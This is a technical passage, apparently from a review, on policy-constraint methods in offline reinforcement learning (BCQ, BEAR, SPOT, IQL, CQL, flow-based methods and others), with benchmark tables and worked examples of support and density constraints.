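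A more flexible model, such as BCQ's variational autoencoder, can represent both clusters but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the EMaQ experiments, two models that were about equally good for behavior cloning gave very different results when the algorithm took a maximum over many samples.

The support can be located directly, without a model, by using small neighbourhoods around the actions in the data to approximate it. A theorem from Mao and colleagues gives a number of actions from a single state that is enough to approximate the whole support this way. For actions spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each dimension, and a tolerance of 0.5 per dimension, the theorem gives the following numbers for 95% confidence.

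| Action dimensions | Example | Logged actions needed in one state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One steering angle | 35 |
| 3 | Hopper | About 3,700 |
| 6 | HalfCheetah or Walker2d | About 3 million |

A continuous-control dataset usually has one action per state, so the model has to infer the rest of the support from other states, and its estimate is only as good as that generalisation. Real behaviour is usually much more concentrated than in this example, which makes the support easier to estimate, but there is no simple way to check the estimate from the log.

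### Weak data

A constraint also limits what the policy can learn from poor data. If the best torque in some state is 0.9 and the logged torques there never exceed 0.6, BCQ with a perturbation range of 0.05 can reach 0.65 at most. A density constraint is more limiting, because it ties the policy to the average quality of the behaviour as well as to its range.

#### Discarding the worst episodes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, tried to improve the reference policy by removing bad data. They scored each episode by its average reward per step, or by an average of discounted rewards, and trained only on the episodes that scored above the mean. They report that, with data mixed from random, partly trained and expert policies, filtering improved BEAR, TD3+BC and IQL on four simulated robots.

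Filtering suits data of this kind, in which whole episodes are good or bad. It works less well when good decisions are scattered across mediocre episodes, because the filter may discard pieces that offline learning could have combined. Random outcomes are also a problem because an episode can score well through luck.

The average reward per step can also be misleading when episodes differ in length. An episode that earns 3 per step and ends in a fall after 50 steps has a higher average than one that earns 2.9 per step for 1,000 steps, even though its total reward is 150 and the longer episode's is 2,900.

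#### Ways of using the critic

The way an algorithm turns Q-values into a policy also affects how much it can get from weak data. Park and colleagues separated the two stages in their 2024 study. They trained the critic first, without involving a policy, and then tried three ways of deriving a policy from it:

- Weighted cloning imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those with high values.
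- Sampling draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value, like BCQ without its perturbation network.
- Gradient ascent raises the critic's value directly while a cloning term holds the policy near the data, as in TD3+BC.

The experiments included 15,488 training runs on eight environments and varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. The table gives scores averaged over all those amounts, with IQL as the critic. Exploratory data come from policies trained for variety instead of reward.

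| Data | Weighted cloning | Sampling | Gradient ascent with cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Cheetah, exploratory | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Hopper | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| Large ant maze | 12 | 24 | 17 |

Gradient ascent did at least about as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. Its advantage was largest on the exploratory data, where good actions are scarce and coverage is wide. The choice made less difference on most of the other tasks. Weighted cloning can't produce actions outside the range of the logged ones, and it can overfit when a few highly weighted transitions dominate its training. Sampling can choose only from actions the cloned policy generates. Gradient ascent can go slightly beyond the data, which is risky on a narrow dataset but useful on a varied one.

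### When cloning or one improvement step is enough

BCQ and BEAR repeatedly evaluate the current policy and then improve it, and each round evaluates a policy that has moved away from the one that collected the data. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues tested whether this repetition is worthwhile. Their one-step algorithm learns the behaviour policy's Q-function without needing values for actions outside the data, then uses it to improve the policy once, under a constraint.

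They compared this with two alternatives that used the same Kullback–Leibler penalty. The multi-step version repeats the process several times, training to convergence each time. The iterative version alternates single updates to the value function and the policy, as BEAR does. The table gives normalised D4RL scores from ten seeds, each with the best of six penalty strengths, and includes behaviour cloning for comparison.

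| Dataset | Cloning | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 93.6 | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
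| Walker2d random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step version was best or nearly best on all six datasets from competent policies, and it was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The iterative version often started to learn and then collapsed unless the penalty was strong, in which case all the versions gave similar results.

#### Why repetition hurts

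Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift, which makes a policy harder to evaluate the further it moves from the data. The other, which they call iterative error exploitation, comes from using the same data in every round. Suppose each state-action pair has a fixed error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ that depends on the dataset and not on the policy. The estimated Q-function is then

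$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The errors act as an extra reward. At a discount of 0.99, a policy that collects an average error of 0.1 per step has an estimated return that is 10 too high. With each round of improvement, the policy collects more of this false reward, whereas a single round uses values estimated along the behaviour policy's trajectories, where the errors are small.

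They illustrate this with a gridworld that has one good state with a reward of 1 and many bad states, whose rewards are random with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A single sample from a bad state has a 6.7% chance of being higher than 1. With enough rarely visited bad states, a few will look better than the good one by chance, and repeated improvement spreads those overestimates across the grid.

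A control experiment on HalfCheetah supports the second cause. The researchers trained new Q-functions on fresh data from the same behaviour policy to evaluate the policies produced by the iterative algorithm. The new Q-functions did not tend to overestimate in the same way, although their squared error still grew as the policies moved away from the data. Reusing the data therefore caused most of the overestimation, and distribution shift caused the remaining error.

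#### Why some tasks need repetition

The behaviour policy's Q-function gives the expected return from taking one action and then following the behaviour policy. Suppose action L ends the episode with a reward of 1, and action R leads to a second state where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0. The behaviour policy took the rewarding action 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.99, R is worth $0.99 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.99$ under the behaviour policy, so a one-step learner chooses L and gets 1. With a second round of evaluation, which uses the improved choice in the second state, the learner values R at 9.9 and switches to it.

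Repetition therefore helps when good behaviour requires several departures from the data and coverage is good enough to keep errors small. The random datasets meet both conditions, and multi-step or iterative learning did best on two of the three. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium data from HalfCheetah, one-step learning overtook the iterative version with surprisingly little medium data in the mix.

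In Park and colleagues' 2024 experiments on the large ant maze, all three ways of deriving a policy scored 0 when the critic estimated the behaviour policy's values. IQL, which tries to estimate optimal values, scored between 12 and 24. The data contain few rewards and long, inefficient paths, so the behaviour policy's values are little help in choosing actions.

Cloning alone is enough only if the demonstrations are already good. In the original BEAR experiments, it about matched BEAR on near-optimal data, but in the table above, one step of improvement beat cloning on every dataset. Park and colleagues note, though, that when a user can get more expert demonstrations, cloning them often works better than offline reinforcement learning, even with plenty of data for the offline method.

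### Long tasks

If distribution shift were the only obstacle, enough data with good coverage should overcome it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with up to a billion transitions, a thousand times as many as in a typical D4RL dataset. In three of their four simulated tasks, a robot arm rearranges cubes or solves one of two button puzzles. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agent has to reach a given goal, and the data come from scripted policies that move around at random or carry out random subtasks.

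The researchers removed as many other difficulties as they could, giving the agent exact states instead of images and dropping goals that might require it to generalise beyond the data. They then trained four methods: IQL, SAC+BC, a cloning method, and a contrastive method that learns values without bootstrapping. SAC+BC, which combines an online algorithm with a cloning penalty, is the closest of the four to BEAR.

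None of the four solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions. All failed completely on the hardest cube task, and on the others their scores often stopped improving well below 100%. Increasing the SAC+BC networks to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest one, and a run took eight days. The researchers also varied the policy type, network design, learning rate, batch size and regularisation strength, among other settings, but no change helped substantially across all the tasks.

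The same algorithms solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, so the data did not cause the failure. But fewer objects also make a task simpler in other ways, so Park and colleagues built a problem in which only the length varies. It has $H$ states in a row and two actions. One moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of $-1$ at each step until it reaches the goal.

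In the first state, the right action is worth $-(H-1)$ and the wrong one $-H$. With 4,096 states, the learner has to distinguish −4,095 from −4,096. If every backup added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the error in the first state would be about 41 after 4,096 backups. Targets that span 64 steps need only 64 backups, so the error would be 0.64.

Experiments by Park and colleagues support this reasoning. They compared ordinary deep Q-learning, which uses one-step targets, with a version that uses 64-step targets, on problems with 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the problem got longer, and its Q-values were less accurate. The datasets covered the problem evenly, including both actions, so a policy constraint would have had no unfamiliar actions to exclude. BCQ and BEAR reduce the error that enters at each backup, but both still need one backup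 per step, and the remaining errors accumulate.

Shortening the chain of backups improved results on the large robot tasks as well, sometimes using only multi-step targets. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it can make the optimal policy impossible to identify from any amount of data, and describes three ways this happens. The choice between L and R shows a simple form of the problem. A two-step target for R adds up the logged rewards, and 90% of the logged continuations have no reward, so R is again valued at 0.99 and the learner chooses L. It is still an open question which tasks and datasets are safe for shorter horizons.

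## Later ways of enforcing the constraint

BCQ can find a rare good action only if it is among the few candidates it samples at random. BEAR penalises the distance between two small samples of actions, and its actor rarely stays within the limit. Both also rely on a model of the behaviour policy that can be wrong. Later algorithms address one or more of these weaknesses. Mao and colleagues sort such algorithms by whether they use density, support or sample constraints. Under a sample constraint, the learning target uses only actions recorded in the dataset.

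### Letting the policy choose the latent code

BCQ decodes random latent codes into actions, so common actions dominate its candidates. In PLAS, Zhou and colleagues replaced the random codes with codes chosen by a deterministic policy. They first train the VAE and freeze it. The policy then outputs a code for each state, the decoder turns the code into an action, and the critic's gradient flows back through the decoder to the policy. If only a tenth of the codes decode to steering, the policy can still pick one of them every time. The policy network's structure limits the codes it can output, so PLAS doesn't need a penalty like BEAR's, which competes with the Q-value.

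The table gives normalised D4RL scores from three seeds.

| Dataset | BCQ | BEAR | PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.7 | 53.4 | 96.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 57.5 | 40.1 | 89.6 |
| Hopper medium | 54.5 | 52.1 | 32.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 53.1 | 59.1 | 44.6 |
| Point maze, large | 6.2 | 4.6 | 122.7 |
| Moving a ball, expert | 41.6 | 98.6 | 106.9 |

PLAS did much better on mixed data and worse on data from a single mediocre policy, where the best action may lie just outside the data. Adding a small shift to each action, as BCQ does, raised the Walker2d medium score to 64.8 when the shift was limited to 0.05, but a limit of 0.2 cut the Hopper medium score to 2.5.

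Zhou and colleagues also found a mistake in the first release of D4RL. Its Hopper medium-expert dataset combined expert data with the medium-replay data instead of the medium data. On the correct mixture, BCQ's score fell from 110.9 to 62.7 and BEAR's from 96.3 to 82.0, while PLAS scored 111.0 on both versions. The 2020 scores therefore overstate BCQ's performance on this dataset.

Another PLAS experiment used a real robot arm, which had to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The data were about 7,000 steps from an earlier online run and 300 steps from a trained policy. Behavior cloning failed and BCQ did no better. BEAR started well and then declined, while PLAS finished close to the expert.

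Limiting the codes does not guarantee that the actions stay within the data. Suppose again that half the drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right. The decoder is continuous, so some codes between those for left and those for right produce driving straight ahead. Random sampling seldom picks these codes, but a policy that searches for the highest value will find them if the critic overrates going straight.

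### Penalising unlikely actions directly

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected to BEAR's indirect test of the support. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates how probable the behaviour policy makes the actor's chosen action and adds that estimate to the objective of TD3:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lambda \log \hat\pi_\beta(\pi(s)|s)\big]$$

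SPOT gets the estimate $\hat\pi_\beta$ from a VAE like BCQ's, but uses it to score actions instead of generating them. The negative of the VAE's training loss is a lower bound on an action's log-probability, so it can serve as a score for any action. SPOT also divides the Q-values by their average absolute value, as TD3+BC does.

Suppose the logged drivers braked 90% of the time, steered 10% of the time, and accelerated once in a million decisions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, SPOT steers only if the rescaled value of steering exceeds that of braking by more than 0.22, and accelerates only if the gain over braking is more than 1.37. The penalty varies even among actions within the support, so it favours common actions over rare ones. For a deterministic policy choosing from a finite list of actions, $-\log \pi_\beta$ is exactly the KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

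*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a penalty that is zero inside the support and jumps to $\lambda$ at the boundary, so a small error in the estimated density can switch the whole penalty on or off. The paper describes the VAE's density estimates as considerably wrong and therefore replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in many steps.

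Wu, Wu and colleagues compared algorithms at matched strengths of constraint, which they measured by the estimated density of each policy's least likely 5% of actions. SPOT had the best return at every strength. BEAR satisfied only a loose constraint and performed poorly. Replacing SPOT's VAE with a single Gaussian lowered performance, especially on the medium-expert data and the ant mazes.

Since SPOT changes only the actor's loss, a user with access to the environment can weaken the penalty and continue training online. After a million online steps in the six ant mazes, SPOT's average score rose from 61.3 to 94.8, while that of implicit Q-learning (IQL) rose from 63.1 to 81.7. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by running policies in the simulator.

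### Distilling a flow model

A flow model generates an action by moving a random point step by step. Training draws a random noise vector $z$ and a logged action $a$, joins them with a straight line, and picks a point on the line:

$$x_t = (1-t)z + ta$$

A network $v(t, x_t; s)$ then learns to predict the direction $a - z$. If the noise is −0.4 and the logged action is 0.8, the halfway point is 0.2 and the direction is 1.2. Where lines to different actions pass through the same point, the network learns their average direction. To generate an action, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps, often ten. The generated paths cannot cross, so in the driving example some noise values end at left turns and the others at right turns.

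The steps make a flow model awkward to improve. Raising the critic's value would mean sending gradients back through all ten, which is slow and often unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids this by training the flow model $\mu_\theta$ only to clone the data. A second policy, $\mu_\omega$, turns noise into an action in one step and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[-Q\big(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\mu_\omega(s,z) - \mu_\theta(s,z)\big\|^2\Big]$$

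*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as a loop of cloning, critic training and distillation (training one network to copy another's outputs). *GoldenStart* (2026) notes that the finished policy runs quickly because it needs no repeated steps.

The cloned model and the new policy receive the same noise, so each noise value has its own reference action. If the cloned model maps a noise value to a right turn at 0.8, the constraint pulls the new policy toward 0.8 for that value. TD3+BC's cloning term instead pulls the policy toward the average of the two groups.

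The penalty depends only on how far an action moves, so a move of 0.2 adds the same penalty whether it ends among logged actions or in a gap between them. *ReFORM* proves that this kind of limit, on the Wasserstein distance, can never guarantee that the policy stays within the support. The right penalty strength $\alpha$ also depends on the task.

### Bounding the noise

ReFORM, released in February 2026, returns to PLAS's idea with a flow model as the decoder. Flow models usually start from Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so a policy that can choose any noise could pick a value far from those the decoder trained on, and the resulting action could be anything. ReFORM's cloned model instead starts from noise spread evenly over a ball of fixed radius. All noise in the ball is within the range the decoder trained on, so every resulting action is one the cloned policy could produce.

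A second flow model chooses the noise. It starts from a random point in the ball and moves it in steps towards noise whose decoded action has a high Q-value. If a step would take the point outside the ball, to $\hat z$, the algorithm removes the outward part of the movement:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \hat z - \langle v\,\Delta t,\ n\rangle\, n, \qquad n = \frac{\hat z}{\|\hat z\|}$$

Here $v\,\Delta t$ is the attempted step. For example, in a ball of radius 1, a step of (0.3, 0.4) from the point (0.9, 0) would end at (1.2, 0.4), which is 1.26 from the centre. The correction moves the point to (0.81, 0.27), at a distance of 0.85. In general, the corrected point is the old point's component along the direction $n$, so it is never farther from the centre than the old point was, and the noise stays in the ball.

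The guarantee covers the support of the cloned policy, which may be wider than that of the data. A flow model is continuous, so it has the same problem as PLAS with gaps in the data. A thin band of noise between the regions for left and right turns decodes to actions in the middle. The ReFORM paper acknowledges that its policy inherits the cloned model's errors.

ReFORM was tested on OGBench, a 2025 benchmark of simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. Each of 20 tasks had clean data from an expert policy and noisy data from a poor one, giving 40 settings. ReFORM used the same hyperparameters in every setting, with three seeds. The comparison included Flow Q-Learning at three penalty strengths and DSRL, which uses a single Gaussian to choose the noise for a cloned model.

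ReFORM had the best overall score distribution on both kinds of data. On the clean data, DSRL and Flow Q-Learning came next, with constraint strengths tuned on those environments. Both dropped sharply on the noisy data, where Flow Q-Learning did better with a tenth of the tuned penalty. This is expected of a density constraint when the behaviour policy is poor, and it shows how much performance depends on a coefficient that an offline user cannot tune. ReFORM learned more slowly than the penalty methods on expert data, where staying very close to the demonstrations helps.

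ReFORM learned nothing on a cube-moving task when its noise came from an unbounded Gaussian. Truncating the Gaussian worked only at some radii, and never as well as drawing the noise uniformly from a ball.

### Spreading the policy over good actions

An overlapping team released LASER in October 2026 after finding that ReFORM-style training can still fail inside the support. In a small two-dimensional task, a policy that simply maximised the critic's value settled on almost one action per state. The critic then developed a false peak, and the agent got stuck against a wall. *LASER* adds a reward for spreading the noise widely, with weight $\alpha$. For a fixed critic, the best noise distribution inside the ball is

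$$\pi^*(z|s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,z)/\alpha\big)$$

where $Q(s,z)$ is the value of the action that $z$ decodes to. At the default $1/\alpha = 10$, noise worth 0.1 more is 2.7 times as likely, and noise worth 1 more is about 22,000 times as likely.

LASER's developers present this as separate from keeping the policy near the data, but in the default version the two are the same. Noise spread evenly over the ball reproduces the cloned policy, and a flow model maps each noise point to its own action. In terms of actions, the formula therefore becomes

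$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

which is the solution to a problem with a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$. The penalty is weak at the default setting. An action that the cloned policy takes 1% of the time becomes more likely than all the others together once it is worth 0.46 more than they are. The developers also tried a decoder trained on unevenly spread noise, which separates the two effects. Final success rates were similar, but they tested only one task.

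LASER's average success rate was at least 95% of the best method's in 34 of 40 OGBench settings, and was 100% in 13. Values of $1/\alpha$ from 5 to 20 gave similar results. LASER's own hyperparameters stayed fixed across tasks, but the number of actions planned at once and the conservatism of the critic's targets varied by environment for every method. LASER uses adjoint matching to avoid computing gradients through the flow steps, which made training 3.6 times as fast.

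### Learning only from logged actions

To avoid evaluating unseen actions, IQL adds a state-value network $V(s)$, which estimates how good the better logged actions in a state are. Averaging the logged values would give the value of the behaviour policy, and taking their maximum would need many actions from the same state. IQL uses an expectile, which lies between the two. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines it through an asymmetric squared error:

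$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.9, an action better than the current estimate gets weight 0.9 and a worse one gets 0.1, so the estimate moves up. At $\tau = 0.5$, the estimate is the plain average.

Suppose 10% of the logged actions in a state are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. The estimate settles where the weighted upward pull from the actions worth 10 equals the weighted downward pull from the actions worth 0.

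| $\tau$ | Estimated value of the state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 |

*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the full set of losses. The Q-function is trained towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the policy is trained by behavior cloning with weights $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$.

In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a second state like the one above, one-step learning valued the second state at 1.0 and took the immediate reward. With $\tau = 0.7$, IQL values the second state at 2.1 and correctly chooses that state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents IQL's main lesson as being that offline learning can improve on the data without maximising over unsupported actions.

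The expectile also undervalues rare successes. If reaching the reward takes five such choices in a row, and the good action again makes up 10% of the data at each one, an expectile of 0.9 halves the value at every step. Ignoring discounting, the first state's estimated value is 0.31 instead of 10. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 gives 6.5, but the estimate depends more on the highest values, which may be errors. Mao and colleagues add that IQL cannot find a good action that is missing from the data.

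### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works on the critic and leaves the actor's objective as it was. It adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy prefers and raises those of logged actions:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

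CQL leaves the actor free to choose any action. It uses only logged actions and samples from its own actor, whereas BEAR needs a fitted model of the behaviour policy.

The penalty can also shrink the differences in value that the actor learns from. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) varied $\alpha$ on an OGBench task with two cubes and measured the share of the actor's actions that fell outside a region containing 95% of a cloned policy's actions. That share was lowest at $\alpha = 2$, but success peaked at $\alpha = 10$. At higher $\alpha$, success fell and the policy moved no closer to the data. The paper calls this the support-value trade-off and suggests that a very strong penalty lowers values broadly, so the critic's values no longer separate good actions from bad ones.

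### Different limits for different actions

BCQ allows the same small shift around every candidate action. The neighbourhood constraint of Mao and colleagues varies it. In November 2025 they introduced ANQ, whose learning target may use any action close enough to a logged one:

$$\|\tilde a - a\| \le \epsilon\, \exp\big(-\alpha A(s,a)\big)$$

The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is positive for actions better than the state's estimated value. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1, the radius is 0.04 around an action with an advantage of 1 and 0.27 around one with an advantage of −1. In the earlier example of weak data, the best torque was 0.9 and the logged torques stopped at 0.6. The larger radius would reach 0.87 there, compared with 0.65 for BCQ. Mao and colleagues reason that expert actions cluster tightly and need little room, while poor actions leave more to gain. The drawback is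 that the search goes furthest from the data where the logged actions are worst, and it relies on the critic there.

In ANQ, an auxiliary network predicts the best shift for each logged action, and IQL's expectile regression then picks out the best shifted actions in a state. The final policy clones the shifted actions with weights that favour high values. ANQ needs no model of the behaviour policy. Training replaces the radius with a penalty on the size of the shift, so the limit is soft.

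The table averages the D4RL scores that Mao and colleagues report, over 15 locomotion datasets and six ant mazes.

| Algorithm | Locomotion | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| BCQ | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The ant-maze scores for BCQ and BEAR match those from the benchmark's first release, so they are not strictly comparable with the other scores. On locomotion, BCQ scores close to CQL and TD3+BC, while BEAR scores far lower.

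Mao and colleagues also mixed random and expert data in different proportions. ANQ generally did best, and its lead over CQL, IQL and SPOT grew as the share of expert data fell. Its performance also dropped less than that of IQL and SPOT when the researchers deleted part of the ant-maze data. When ANQ's penalty was too weak, its Q-values diverged in some runs, as expected from the usual account of extrapolation error.

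### One dial from support to cloning

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, treat the choice of constraint as a number to learn. They maximise the Q-value plus a reward for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, while requiring the policy's actions to have a minimum average log-probability under the behaviour policy. The best policy is

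$$\pi_\lambda(a|s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,\pi_\beta(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of that requirement. Suppose steering, at 10% in the log, is worth $3\alpha$ more than braking, at 90%. The table gives the probability of steering at different settings.

| $\lambda/\alpha$ | Type of constraint | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | 95% |
| 0.5 | Between support and density | 87% |
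| 1 | KL density | 69% |
| 2 | Between density and cloning | 20% |

At $\lambda = 0$, the formula does not include the behaviour policy, so on its own it would allow any action. The support constraint comes from training the policy by weighted cloning of logged actions. Each action's weight is then proportional to $\exp(A/\alpha)/\pi_\beta$, which cancels out how common the action is. An action that the behaviour policy took once in a thousand decisions gets a thousand times the usual weight, so one lucky record can have a large effect.

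The algorithm, ACPO, raises $\lambda$ when the policy's actions become too improbable and lowers it when they are more probable than the constraint requires. In Han and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda$ often rose early, when the critic was least reliable, and later declined. ACPO outperformed versions with $\lambda$ fixed at the support, KL and near-cloning settings on all six datasets.

On D4RL, ACPO averaged 89.2 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 85.9 for SPOT and 66.9 for BCQ. On the ant mazes it averaged 72.0, slightly below two methods that use diffusion models. On NeoRL2, a benchmark with delays and disturbances like those in industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, ACPO averaged 73.2 over seven datasets and was best on four of them. TD3+BC averaged 64.1 and the logged data 60.9. Those results come from three seeds.

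The user still has to choose the minimum log-probability, so part of the tuning problem moves from $\lambda$ to that threshold. The method also uses a single $\lambda$ for all states, which does little to handle data that is more varied in some states than in others.

Two studies disagree about whether a VAE or a Gaussian is better for estimating behaviour density. In the SPOT study, Wu, Wu and colleagues found the Gaussian worse. Han and colleagues found that the two gave similar results on most of their nine locomotion datasets, but that the VAE did clearly worse on two Walker2d datasets. They traced this to the VAE assigning too high a probability to logged actions with added noise. The two studies' algorithms use the density differently, and neither study shows which estimator is safer on new data.

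### Disagreement about the categories

The researchers also disagree about which algorithms belong in which category.

| Algorithm | Category according to Mao and colleagues | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Support | Zhou and colleagues: limited by the data's density |
| BEAR | Support | Wu, Wu and colleagues: an indirect constraint through a divergence |
| CQL | Density | Wu, Wu and colleagues: pessimistic values, separate from policy constraints |
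| IQL | Sample | Han and colleagues: density |
| TD3+BC | Density | Han and colleagues: a form of weighted cloning |

Some of these differences come from classifying different parts of the algorithm. IQL learns values from logged actions only, which makes it a sample constraint, but its policy step is weighted cloning, which has the same solution as a KL penalty. CQL puts no limit on the actor, but its effect on an action's value depends on the ratio of the policy's probability of that action to the behaviour policy's.

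Researchers also disagree about whether to constrain support or density. Kumar and colleagues, and later Mao and colleagues and ReFORM, favour support constraints and attribute poor results on noisy data to density constraints. But the successful versions often depend on a preference for common actions. SPOT's penalty is larger for rarer actions even inside the support, and LASER's formula multiplies by the cloned policy's density. ACPO's results suggest that the best degree of preference varies by dataset and during training. If so, choosing between support and density matters less than letting the constraint loosen where the critic is reliable.

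### Improving the policy only at deployment

Lin, Shan and colleagues question whether the actor should learn from the critic at all, since an offline actor never collects the data that would correct the critic. They trained three actors from the same starting point and measured how often each one's actions fell outside the region that held 95% of cloned actions. The rate was 6.8% for the cloned actor, 16.8% for an actor that followed the critic's gradient with a cloning penalty, and 31.3% for one trained by weighted cloning.

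Their alternative trains a flow model to clone the data, freezes it, and trains a critic without it. At deployment, the agent samples $N$ actions from the flow model and takes the one the critic scores highest. EMaQ chooses actions the same way, but it also uses its cloned policy to train the critic. They tested their alternative on 30 OGBench tasks in which the agent must reach a given goal. The table gives average success rates in percent over five seeds.

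| Environment | Cloning | IQL with its own actor | Cloned actor, IQL critic | Cloned actor, Q-learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| Humanoid maze | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 |
| Ant soccer | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Scene | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 |

Across all tasks, replacing IQL's actor raised the average from 47.9% to 68.5%. A plain Q-learning critic also did well, probably because it only has to rank actions that the cloned policy proposes. Lin and colleagues attribute the Q-learning critic's advantage on the puzzle to IQL's expectile, which weakens the effect of rare successes in long tasks, as in the five-choice example.

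Much of the gain came from choosing among several candidates. On the puzzle, IQL with its own actor rose from 32% to 71.6% when the critic picked the best of four proposals from that actor. The frozen cloned actor reached 78.2% with 16 proposals. This 6.6-point gap is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it is only weak evidence that training the actor on the critic is itself harmful.

The result also conflicts with the 2024 study by Park and colleagues, in which following the critic's gradient usually beat sampling from a cloned policy. The two studies used different tasks and policy models, and Lin and colleagues' main IQL comparison covered a narrower range of ways for the actor to learn from the critic.

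Sampling more actions did not always help, as in EMaQ's earlier results on medium-expert data. With the IQL critic on the two-cube task, the success rate was 5% with one sampled action, 77% with four and 62% with 32. The number of sampled actions can be changed without retraining, and choosing among 32 took under a millisecond.

Lin and colleagues name coverage as the main limitation. Like BCQ, their method seldom finds a good action that the data barely contain.
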